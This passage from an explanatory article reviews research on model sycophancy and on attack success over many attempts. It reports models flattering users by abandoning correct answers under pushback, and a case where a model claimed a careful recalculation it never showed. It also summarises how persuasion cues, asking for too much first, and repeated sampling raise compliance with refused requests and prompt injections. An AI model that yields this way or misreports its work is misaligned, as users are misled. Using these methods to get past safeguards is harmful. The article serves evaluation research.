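Because of the substances chosen, the study also doesn't show how often a model yields to persuasion on requests it firmly refuses. It does show that persuasion can make a model more likely to grant borderline requests, which would be hard to explain if the mixed outcomes on those requests were only noise around a fixed level of resistance.

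The same change in odds can raise the compliance rate by very different amounts, depending on the starting rate. Going from 35.3 to 51.3 percent roughly doubles the odds of compliance, from 0.55 to 1.05. If persuasion also doubled the odds for a request that a model grants once in 1,000 attempts, the model would grant it about twice in 1,000, an increase of 0.1 percentage points instead of 16.

The multiplier may vary, however. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes one case from the study in which a claimed family tie raised Haiku's compliance from 6 to 66 percent, multiplying the odds by about 30. In the 2025 pilot, GPT-4o mini complied with the bare drug request in 0.7 percent of conversations, but in all 1,000 after it had answered a milder question. Its near-total refusal of the bare request also depended on wording, since it complied with the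 same request 99.9 percent of the time when the control was worded differently.

In the GPT-4o results, compliance was 0 percent both with and without persuasion in 10 of 49 combinations of request and principle. This figure doesn't measure how often persuasion overcame a firm refusal, because the researchers included only combinations where persuasion had no effect. A combination where compliance rose from 0 under persuasion would have counted among the others. Estimating how often persuasion overcomes firm refusals would require testing the same persuasive prompts on a random sample of requests that the models always refuse without persuasion.

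Models also differ in which requests they tend to refuse. Jordan asked two OpenAI models plainly for the same six substances, four times each. GPT-5 mini refused at least three of the four requests for five of the substances, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so for only one. One model may therefore readily grant most of the requests that are borderline for another.

Jordan's other data give a rough idea of how common boundary items are in recent commercial models. Six models each received thousands of harmless or controversial prompts, and Jordan then sent each refused prompt four more times to the model that had refused it. Between 1.9 percent (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 15.0 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of these prompts drew both refusals and answers. These shares depend heavily on how one treats replies the two judges disagreed on, and they rise to between 22 and 35 percent under the most permissive rule. Four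 samples also miss many boundary items with low yield rates.

### Why persuasion might work

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models, but offer a two-part explanation. People in human writing often defer to experts, return favours and help their relatives, so a model trained to continue such text learns that mentions of expertise, favours or kinship tend to precede agreement. Human raters then reward replies that seem polite and cooperative, which may strengthen the model's tendency to agree.

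If meaningless text worked as well as a social cue, that would count strongly against this account. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, using five open models and harmless requests. They gave each model two conflicting instructions and put a short phrase before the second. The models followed only the second instruction about 4 percent of the time with no added phrase, 26 percent with a nonsense phrase and roughly half the time with a social cue. Social meaning therefore matters, but nearly half of the increase came from adding any text at all. The matched controls in the persuasion study add similar text, so they should remove most of that effect.

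If the account is right, the source of a cue should also matter. Two of the researchers told Dolan that models were more likely to do something when told that a survey of people favoured it, while a survey of AIs had no effect. This is consistent with models having learned the habit from human writing, but the researchers gave no figures.

If models learn the habit from text, traces of it should exist before any training on human feedback. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the components that carry a user's stated opinion into the answer already worked in the base model, and further training more than doubled the effect of the strongest ones. But this finding is about agreement with opinions, and different components may be involved when a model is persuaded to grant a request it would otherwise refuse.

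Some of the results have simpler explanations. In the commitment condition, the conversation already contains a compliant answer to a similar question, and the model may be continuing the pattern. An expert's involvement, or a claim that students often study the topic, could also work as false evidence that the request is legitimate. Complying because of that evidence would show gullibility rather than susceptibility to social pressure. Praise and favours are cleaner tests of social pressure because they reveal little about the requester's intent, and they had the smallest effects. But a family tie also reveals little about intent, and it had the second-largest effect.

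### Asking for too much first

If models learned persuasion from human writing, other techniques that work on people should work on them too. Jordan tested the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, gets refused, and then asks for something smaller. In Cialdini's original 1975 experiment, half of the people who refused the larger request agreed to the smaller one, compared with 17 percent of those asked only for the smaller one. Later studies found the effect reliable but usually small.

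Jordan wrote 60 requests for a negative opinion, such as which company in some industry is worst at admitting its mistakes. The larger version of that request asked the model to rank every company, present the ranking as objective fact and insult anyone who disagreed. Nine models received each smaller request ten times on its own, ten times after the larger version, ten after a harmless question on the same topic and ten after an unrelated large request. A reply counted as compliance only if two judge models from other companies agreed that the model had complied.

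| | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request | Change from asking directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
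| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 |

The technique worked on four Claude models and backfired on three other models. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro granted requests at similar rates when asked directly, but the same larger requests moved their rates in opposite directions. Differences in later training might explain this. A habit learned from human writing can't explain it by itself, since all of these models presumably learned from a great deal of similar text.

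The choice of control also matters here. On all nine models, compliance was higher after the larger request than after the harmless question, so a researcher who used only that control would have concluded that the technique works on every model. But the harmless question itself lowered compliance, which made the technique look helpful on three models where it made the smaller request less likely to succeed.

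Part of the human effect did carry over. Every model complied more after the related large request than after an unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. Jordan suggests that models try to stay consistent with their previous reply. A model that refused to rank every company as a matter of fact can still give a single opinion without contradicting itself, but a model that refused to write something harmful would contradict itself by writing a smaller piece of it.

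Jordan selected these requests because Opus 5 sometimes refused them, usually on the grounds that it would only be guessing, so they don't test whether models can be persuaded to comply with dangerous requests. No model became significantly more compliant on refused prompts from public benchmarks, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Opus 5's compliance rate fell by 13 points on these prompts, but there were only 30 of them, so the drop could be chance.

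The effect also varied greatly between requests. On Opus 5, its standard deviation across requests was 31 points, after removing the noise from sampling each request only ten times. If the effect of persuasion varied as much between regulated substances, estimating the average effect for all such substances from only six would give a standard error of about 13 points, however often the researchers repeated each prompt. The variation may be smaller in the persuasion study, which averaged over three models and seven principles, but testing more substances would improve that estimate far more than repeating each prompt more often.

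Changing what a request asked for had a much larger effect than asking for too much first. Jordan took 265 benchmark requests that models had sometimes refused, all for usable material, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. Jordan didn't test paraphrases that still asked for the usable material, so the new wording alone may account for some of the change.

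## Pushing back on an answer

In a pushback test, the user objects to the model's answer without giving a reason, and the tester checks whether the answer changes. Dropping a correct answer just because someone doubts it is sycophancy. But the answer may also change because the model gives different answers when sampled repeatedly on the same question, even without an objection.

Suppose a model picks option A in 70 percent of samples and option B in 30 percent. Two independent samples differ with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$, or 42 percent. If the answer after an objection were just a new sample, a tester would record a flip rate of 42 percent even though the objection had no effect.

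The second answer isn't really independent, though, because the first one is still in the conversation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that models become more confident in an answer after giving it and resist changing it, but also give too much weight to advice that contradicts it.

The right baseline also depends on how the tester asks again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 198 difficult science questions to GPT-4o. When they asked the same question in two separate calls, the model gave different answers in 22.4 percent of pairs. When the model could see its previous answer and the researchers simply asked it to answer again, it changed 8.8 percent of its answers. When they told it to reconsider, it changed 16.7 percent. So a flip rate of 17 percent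 after an objection might be due entirely to the model being asked to reconsider.

Their main experiment was a debate among five copies of GPT-4o. Of the answers that changed after a copy saw what the others had said, 55 percent also changed when the copy reconsidered alone, though not always to the same answer. This share is probably higher than usual because the experiment used only questions on which the copies initially disagreed.

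### Measuring how divided a model is

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured this division before applying any pressure. They gave six open models and GPT-5.4 questions with ten options each, on medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business. The open models answered every question 100 times at temperature 1, and GPT-5.4 answered a smaller set 50 times. The researchers summarised each question's answers by their entropy:

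$$H = -\sum_a \hat p(a)\,\log_2 \hat p(a)$$

Here $\hat p(a)$ is the share of samples that chose option $a$. If all 100 samples agree, the entropy is 0. A split of 90 to 10 gives 0.47 bits, and an even split between two options gives 1 bit.

For the pushback, Guo and colleagues cut each question down to four options, the correct one and three random wrong ones. After the model chose, they offered a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked it to decide between its own answer and the new one. The switch rate is how often it took the new option. These are the averages across the seven models:

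| | All questions | All earlier samples agreed | Earlier samples differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

The gap varies widely between models. On economics, Llama 3.3 70B switched its answer on 7 percent of the questions where its samples had agreed and 77 percent of the others. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 5.5 and 21.9 percent. Olmo 3.1 32B showed no difference on business questions.

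Uncertainty clearly makes models more likely to switch answers, but it doesn't explain most switches. GPT-5.4's three economics rates imply that its samples differed on only about a tenth of the questions, so roughly 70 percent of its switches must have come from questions on which all 50 samples had agreed.

### Is yielding under full agreement sycophancy?

Guo and colleagues call it "pure sycophancy" when a model switches away from an answer it gave in every sample, and they attribute this to the training that makes models agreeable. Too few samples can't explain the switching, because a hundred matching answers imply at most about a 3 percent chance of a different one, well below most of the switch rates.

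A more serious problem is that the pushback used a different version of the question. Suppose a model always picks the same wrong answer out of ten options. The later exchange had a five-in-nine chance of omitting that answer, in which case the model would be defending a substitute it might not be confident in. There was also a one-in-nine chance that the model's usual answer was the "new" option, in which case switching would mean returning to it. If half of a model's unanimous answers were wrong, these two situations would affect about a third of its unanimous questions. They may help explain the high rates on the medical questions, if models were more often confidently wrong there.

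The pressure was also very mild. In the main experiment, the model was asked to consider an alternative and re-evaluate the question, but wasn't told that anyone believed the alternative. Several models switched more often when the alternative was attributed to the user or an expert. The experiment had no control in which the model reconsidered without being given an alternative.

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six small open models at temperature 0 and found that such a control can make a large difference. When they asked a model to double-check a correct answer, it switched to a wrong one 10.3 percent of the time. When they inserted six unattributed lines asserting the same wrong answer, the rate rose to 66.5 percent. Attributing the lines to a panel of experts raised it only to 79.4 percent, and attributing them to unnamed people lowered it to 57.4 percent.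 Most of the change therefore came from the repeated assertion. It would be misleading to call the switching deference to a person when the prompt mentioned nobody, though the model may still have treated the text as evidence.

The claim that training plays a role has better support. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with chat models trained from them. They measured separately how far the model's own answer was ahead of the alternative and how much of that lead a suggestion removed. A flip rate combines the two, because an answer flips only if the suggestion removes the whole lead. A model can therefore flip less often just because it started out more certain.

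When the user only expressed doubt, the base models mostly kept their answers. Every chat model changed its answer more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty, though more certain answers changed less often. When the user named an alternative, greater certainty did little to stop most chat models from changing their answers. OLMo 2 changed all of its most certain answers, and Llama 3.1 changed nearly all of them. Qwen 2.5 was an exception, changing nearly 100 percent of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones. These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, so models that reason first may behave differently.

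A model that changes a settled answer only because a user favours another one is sycophantic in the sense used here, whatever the underlying cause. The word "pure" also suggests that only a wish to please remains once uncertainty is gone. These experiments don't establish that, since repetition and the invitation to reconsider can both change a model's answer without any social pressure.

### Deleting only the objection

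*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to isolate the effect of a user's objection. Huang and Zhang tested eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 controlled replays. In the main set, the models read 240 short first-person accounts and judged whether each narrator had acted wrongly or acceptably. Each model first judged every account 21 times. The researchers then put one of its answers into a new conversation, added one line from the user, and asked for a final verdict.

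The matched control was identical except that it left out the user's line. The effect of a line $\ell$ is the average difference between the two flip rates over $N$ items:

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(\hat r_{i\ell} - \hat r_{i,\text{control}}\right)$$

Here $\hat r_{i\ell}$ is the share of replays of item $i$ in which the final verdict differs from the answer already in the conversation. If the verdict differs in 40 percent of replays with the objection and 10 percent without it, the effect on that item is 30 percentage points.

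To measure how close an item was to a model's boundary, Huang and Zhang used the share $\hat p$ of the 21 samples that gave one of the two verdicts:

$$u = 1 - |2\hat p - 1|$$

Unanimous samples give $u = 0$, and an even split would give 1. The researchers counted an item as near the boundary if $u$ was at least 0.35, meaning at least 4 of the 21 samples differed from the majority.

They also calculated how often a model would change its answer if it ignored the earlier one and sampled again. It would then leave a minority answer as often as it normally gives the majority answer, which was 79 percent of the time on average for the minority answers in one comparison. In the control, the models left those answers only about a third of the time, so having an answer in the conversation makes a model more likely to keep it, even when it usually gives the other answer.

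A tester who used the redraw as the baseline would therefore overcorrect, and an objection would seem to have had no effect even if it raised the flip rate from 33 to 79 percent. The correction also has to vary by model, because models differ in how readily they change an earlier answer. On a set of arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26 percent of its answers without any objection, while three other models changed at most about 1 percent, even on the hardest problems they were given.

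Models kept an answer more often when it came with reasons, but the reasons helped much less under pressure. Huang and Zhang replaced some answers with a bare verdict or a verdict with the model's own rationale. Without an objection, the models abandoned about 42 percent of the bare minority verdicts and 31 percent of those with a rationale. For majority verdicts, a rationale reduced the effect of a user's opposing opinion by only 3 points on average. In the models where the researchers tried it, filler text with a claim of careful thought but no argument gave much of the same protection.

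### Boundary items and unanimous items

When the user was fairly confident of the opposite verdict, the effect was almost 40 points larger near the boundary than on unanimous items. When the user said the answer didn't seem right, it was 36.5 points larger. These figures pool ten models and exclude GPT-6 Astra, which was added to the study later.

The opposing opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's flip rate by 25.5 points over all items, but by 91.7 points on the ten items near its boundary. If the test had contained equal numbers of near-boundary and unanimous items, the average increase would have been about 55 points. Two benchmarks can therefore give the same model very different scores just because one has more items near the model's boundary.

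Even on the unanimous items, the opinion raised Sonnet 5's flip rate by an average of 17.5 points. One account described pouring water on an open wound to clean it, and all 21 of Sonnet 5's samples called this acceptable. The model kept that verdict in the control but called the action wrong when the user confidently said it was.

Opinions had smaller effects on unanimous items, but these made up 175 to 223 of the 240 items, depending on the model. They therefore accounted for 53 to 61 percent of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most (Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.6 Luna). Some of these items may have been less settled than they looked, since 21 matching samples are compatible with up to a 13 percent chance of the other verdict. But Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern with 50 to 100 samples per question.

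This goes against the simplest form of the undecided-band reading, in which pressure changes only the outcomes of prompts near the boundary. The band exists, and pressure has much larger effects there, but in several models a single sentence of pushback also overturns answers that never varied in sampling. Repeating a question without pressure can identify the answers most likely to change under pressure, but it can't guarantee that the others won't.

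Claude Opus 5 didn't move at any distance from its boundary. The fairly confident opinion had an average effect of 0.0 points, and the model kept even its minority answers. So a model can give different verdicts in fresh conversations and still stick to whichever one it has given. GPT-6 Astra was nearly as steady, with 2 flips in 24,000 replays of its first answers. It was the only model that kept its earlier reasoning in the conversation, which may have helped. On its six most uncertain items, it flipped in 8 of 360 replies under pressure when that reasoning was removed, and in none when it was kept. Nine of the other models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, so their results may not match what users see with reasoning on.

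### Returning to the usual answer

Most pushback tests present an objection to the model's first answer, which may not be its usual one. If a model calls an action acceptable in 80 percent of samples, one test in five will start from its less common answer. The model may then switch answers simply because it usually gives the other one.

Huang and Zhang tested this by putting a model's own minority answers into the conversation. When the user favoured the model's usual verdict, the flip rate rose 33 to 77 percentage points above the control in nine of ten models. The size of the increase depended little on what the objection said. This suggests that almost any objection prompts the model to reconsider, and that reconsidering tends to lead back to its usual answer, rather than that the model is following the user's view. When the user agreed with the minority answer, flips were less likely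 in eight of the ten models, but GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna still abandoned about 39 percent of these answers.

This is regression to the mean, the tendency for a more typical result to follow an unusual one. By contrast, replacing a majority answer with another sample of the same verdict changed the effect of an objection by at most 4.6 points, so the verdict mattered far more than the wording.

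The same problem affects tests that keep only the questions a model answered correctly at first, because some of those answers were lucky. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly only 30 percent of the time. About 30 of them will be included in the test, and if the model returns to its usual wrong answer after an objection, the test will count that as abandoning an answer it could reliably give. Sampling each question several times beforehand would identify these cases.

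### Stated opinions and bare challenges

Huang and Zhang used two main kinds of pressure. In one, the user asserted the opposite verdict, with varying confidence. In the other, the user challenged the answer without offering a verdict. Both kinds can change a model's mind, but they affect different models. These four show the contrast most clearly, with effects in percentage points:

| | User is fairly confident of the opposite verdict | User doubts the answer is right |
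|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

The ten models ranked in a similar order across the three strengths of opinion (average rank correlation 0.82) and across the three polite challenges (0.88). But their rankings under an opinion were almost unrelated to their rankings under a challenge, with an average correlation of −0.01. This separation between the two kinds of pressure shrank somewhat but persisted when the researchers reworded every line and used 80 new accounts. It is much larger than the paraphrase effects discussed earlier, and it means a single sycophancy ranking of these models would depend mainly on which kind of pressure the tester chose.

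The correlation between the two kinds of pressure also depended on the form of the final question. It rose to 0.65 when the question required a yes or a no. Part of that rise was probably an artefact, because pressure also made some models more likely to say "no" whichever way the question was phrased. The correlation was 0.34 for only the phrasing in which a flip required a "yes".

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had models rate moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then argued for a different rating. Most models moved readily towards nearby positions and much less towards distant ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never moved towards a position four or more points away in 157 trials. A model might therefore seem resistant when flatly contradicted but still change its answer in response to a moderate objection.

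Huang and Zhang can't tell whether opinions and challenges differ because opinions name a verdict or because they express confidence in one. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, isolated the effect of naming an answer. They examined SycEval, a benchmark on which models were more sycophantic when the objection came before their answer than when it came after. An objection that comes first has to name the answer it favours. At the two mildest of SycEval's four objection strengths, the later objection didn't name an answer, so the comparison didn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of naming an answer.

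Gupta and colleagues added the missing version, in which the objection comes after the answer and also names an alternative. They tested three small open models, taking 20 samples per question in the multiple-choice runs. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. With naming held constant, the timing result reversed in three of five combinations of model and task format, with models following the user less when the objection came first.

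Some of the naming effect may be a change in which answer a model switches to, rather than in how often it switches. A model that drops its answer after a bare challenge has to choose an alternative itself, and only one of the possible choices counts as a match.

The other flaw they found was where the instruction about answer format appeared. On 36 shared multiple-choice questions, moving a request for a single-letter answer from the objection to the original question raised caving by 19 points in Qwen2.5 3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3 4B. The instruction's wording also changed slightly in that test. In a cleaner test with free-form answers, moving an identical sentence lowered caving by 5.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B and made no measurable difference in Qwen3 4B. A detail like this can make benchmarks disagree about which model is more sycophantic.

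### Correcting an error or giving in

A flip rate also counts a corrected mistake the same as an abandoned correct answer. In Qwen3 4B's multiple-choice run, when the user named the correct answer, the share of replies matching it rose from 13.8 to 42.4 percent, but when the user named a wrong one, the share stayed at 1 or 2 percent. Combining the two cases makes the model look easier to sway, though all of the increase came from accepting correct suggestions.

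Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple formula for the balance. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy before the objection, $c$ the share of wrong answers it then corrects, and $k$ the share of right answers it abandons. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

Pushback raises accuracy when a model's initial accuracy $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$, where $c$ is the share of wrong answers it corrects and $k$ is the share of right answers it abandons. Qwen3 4B answered 66 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly before pushback. When it could use up to 1,024 tokens to respond, it corrected 43.2 percent of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6 percent of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. At these rates, the break-even accuracy is 76 percent, and a model that started at 95 percent would lose nearly 11 points.

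When Lee limited the response to 96 tokens, Qwen3 4B corrected only 12.3 percent of its errors, and its accuracy fell slightly. A test that allows only short replies can therefore hide a model's ability to correct itself. But the model gave its first answer without any reasoning, and Lee ran no control in which it answered again with reasoning but without an objection, so some or all of the gain may come from the reasoning. With more room to reason, the model still abandoned 11.3 percent of the right answers it had given with at least 90 percent confidence.

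Model size seems to matter too. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. Under pushback, the 0.5-billion-parameter model lost five correct answers for every wrong one it repaired, while the 14-billion-parameter model lost 0.7. The researchers counted withdrawn answers separately, because a model that only expresses uncertainty hasn't adopted the wrong answer. Counting these withdrawals as flips could reverse a comparison between kinds of pushback.

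Huang and Zhang examined the same question in arithmetic. Six of their models had to track two counters through many rounds of addition and subtraction, then determine whether one counter ended above or below a threshold. The researchers compared how much an objection raised the flip rate for wrong answers and for right ones. But if a model usually solves a problem, its wrong answers to it are also unusual, so it might correct them by returning to its usual answer.

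To remove this effect, they also used problems the model usually gets wrong, where the unusual answer is the right one. They called the average of the two differences the truth effect:

$$\tau = \frac{T_+ + T_-}{2}$$

$T_+$ is how much more wrong answers move than right ones on problems the model usually gets right, and $T_-$ is the same difference on problems it usually gets wrong. If the pull towards the usual answer is equally strong in both groups, it cancels out in $\tau$, the average of $T_+$ and $T_-$. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, under a fairly confident opposing opinion, $T_+$ was 60.7 points and $T_-$ was 41.4, so $\tau$ was 51. On the same assumption, the pull towards the usual answer added only about 10 points to $T_+$ and subtracted about 10 from $T_-$.

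Sonnet 4.6 mostly corrected itself by redoing the calculation. It showed its working in 15 percent of control replies, but in 70 to 91 percent of replies under four of the six polite objections. Of the replies that showed working under those objections, 85 to 94 percent ended on the correct side. When the user claimed to be certain, 43 percent of replies showed working, and the model more often changed its answer without checking.

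For Haiku 4.5, the truth effect of the same fairly confident opinion was −16.5 points, which means it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. Of its replies under that opinion that showed no working, 98 percent switched sides. In one case, it had correctly answered that the counter ended below 93.5. After the user disagreed, it announced a careful recalculation but showed no working, and it reported a value of 94 when the true value was 87.

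A model's behaviour on moral questions didn't predict its behaviour in arithmetic. Opinions moved GPT-5 mini more than any other model on the moral accounts but barely changed its arithmetic answers, while Haiku 4.5's arithmetic answers moved by 68 to 75 points. The researchers left Opus 5 out of the arithmetic test because it got nearly all the problems right in a trial run. Its steadiness on moral questions therefore doesn't show whether it would correct a mistake when a user objects.

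A model that checks its work can still accept a flawed derivation. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's own answer with a full derivation containing one error that led to a wrong result. When the user then doubted the result, the model corrected it 29 to 41 points less often than when the wrong result appeared without a derivation. On the original problems, a correct derivation likewise made the model less likely to abandon a correct answer.

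## Attackers who may try many times

Persuasion and pushback change the probability that a model gives in on one attempt. An attacker can also keep trying without changing that probability. Researchers usually measure this by attack success within $k$ attempts, the share of targets on which at least one of $k$ attempts works. A target can be a harmful request or a task in which someone has planted instructions for an AI agent.

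Take a single target with a fixed yield rate $y$ and independent attempts. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-y)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$S(k) = 1-(1-y)^k$$

At a yield rate of 1 percent, an attacker has a 9.6 percent chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, a 63 percent chance within 100, and a 99.3 percent chance within 500. When the yield rate $y$ is small, an attacker needs about $0.7/y$ attempts for an even chance of success.

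Real targets have different yield rates. For $P$ targets with rates $y_1, \dots, y_P$, the measure becomes

$$S(k) = 1-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}(1-y_i)^k$$

Extra attempts add little against a target that already fails often and nothing against one that never fails. The curve therefore never rises above the curve for a uniform failure rate with the same average. For model A from the earlier example, which yields 10 percent of the time on every prompt, the curve is close to 100 percent by 50 attempts. For model C, with its undecided band, the curve levels off at 15 percent.

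### Why the average can follow a power law

On any one target, the chance of surviving $k$ attempts falls exponentially. At a yield rate of 10 percent, it is only 0.003 percent after 100 attempts. But averages over many targets often fall much more slowly. Researchers who repeatedly attacked commercial models found that

$$-\log S(k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

When most targets have fallen, the left side is close to the share that survive. That share follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor. With $b = 0.5$, reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many attempts.

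Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain how both patterns can hold at once in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. After $k$ attempts, nearly all the targets with yield rates well above $1/k$ have yielded at least once, and most of those with rates well below $1/k$ have not. How fast the average falls therefore depends on how many targets have rates close to zero.

Suppose the yield rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of targets that survive $k$ attempts is then

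$$\int_0^1 (1-y)^k\,dy = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

After nine attempts, 10 percent of the targets have not yielded. That share falls to 1 percent after 99 attempts and 0.1 percent after 999. The average yield rate is 50 percent per attempt, and if every target had exactly that rate, only 0.2 percent would not have yielded after nine attempts.

More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of yield rates near zero is proportional to $y^{b-1}$. A smaller $b$ means more targets with rates near zero and a slower decline. They checked this on data from attacks using 159 harmful requests. Survival on each request fell exponentially for every model. The averages followed a power law for all the models except Llama 3 8B, which complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts. It had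 no cluster of requests with rates near zero, so its average fell faster than any power law.

The exponent therefore depends on the test set as well as the model. Adding a few dozen requests that the model almost never grants would flatten the curve even if the model stayed the same.

### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

If the spread of yield rates determines the curve, a tester can estimate that spread from a modest number of attempts and calculate the rest of the curve. Feng, Liu and colleagues did this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (January 2026), assuming that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to $y^{\alpha-1}(1-y)^{\beta-1}$. The number of successes in $n$ attempts then follows a beta-binomial distribution, and the tester picks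 the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most likely.

Near zero, the beta density behaves like $y^{\alpha-1}$, so the survivors decline as a power law with exponent $\alpha$. The forecast for a larger number of attempts $N$ starts from the success rate already measured at $n$:

$$S(N) \approx 1-\big(1-S(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 40 percent of requests survive 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, for example, about 16 percent should survive 1,000.

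A request with a true success rate of 0.3 percent has a 74 percent chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but only a 5 percent chance of producing none in 1,000. The obvious alternative, taking each request's observed rate at face value, would treat that request as unbreakable if the first 100 attempts all failed.

Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on 159 requests, using three kinds of attack, two target models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, the beta-binomial method forecast the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive method. The largest error among the twelve beta-binomial forecasts was about 6 points. With 40 requests instead of 159, the average error rose only slightly, to 2.9 points.

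They also found that testing only one attempt can give the wrong answer about which attack is the greater threat. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one kind of attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

These forecasts extrapolate only tenfold beyond the data, and each applies to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge. The beta distribution also rules out yield rates of exactly zero, so it predicts that every target will eventually yield.

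### A rival account without a fixed exponent

In September 2026, Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argued that the curve isn't a power law at all. Biroli's model separates two things an attacker can repeat, which are trying a new variation of the request and sampling another response to the same variation. Variation $a$ of request $b$ succeeds with probability

$$p_{ba} = e^{-c_b - h_{ba}/T}$$

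capped at 1. Here $c_b$ is a barrier that belongs to the request, $h_{ba}$ is a second barrier that differs at random between variations, and $T$ is the temperature. Raising the temperature lowers only the second barrier. A fit at temperature 1 predicted success rates at four other temperatures with roughly four to seven times less error than a version in which both barriers shrank.

The logarithm of the average success rate roughly follows a bell curve across requests. Fewer requests therefore have rates very close to zero than under a beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising with more attempts. In Biroli's data, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred.

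Biroli tested the model by fitting it to up to 100 variations of each of 400 harmful requests and predicting how many requests would survive 10,000 variations. For two small Qwen models, its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta method. On the smaller Qwen model, though, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only when the expected survival was below one in 1,000. Both methods make similar predictions about when most requests will have succeeded, so the choice between them matters mainly for the few that survive longest.

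Another group had reported that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential decline. Biroli attributes this to small test sets. Once attacks have succeeded on all the other requests, the curve depends only on the hardest one, whose chance of having resisted every attempt falls exponentially. Results from random subsets of the requests support this explanation, since the change came later in larger subsets.

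The experiments used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. One judge labelled 4.4 percent of a set of responses unsafe, while another labelled only 0.3 percent of the same responses unsafe. The forecasts remained accurate under both judges, but because the labels differ so much, the forecasts predict each judge's labels more reliably than they predict harm.

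### Prompt-injection results by number of attempts

Few developers publish results that show the effect of repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2026 and found that only Anthropic reported prompt-injection results by number of attempts.

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for the newer models come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and use a later Gray Swan benchmark. The last column is calculated from the single-attempt figure, assuming a uniform yield rate.

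| | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Success within that number | Expected from a uniform rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

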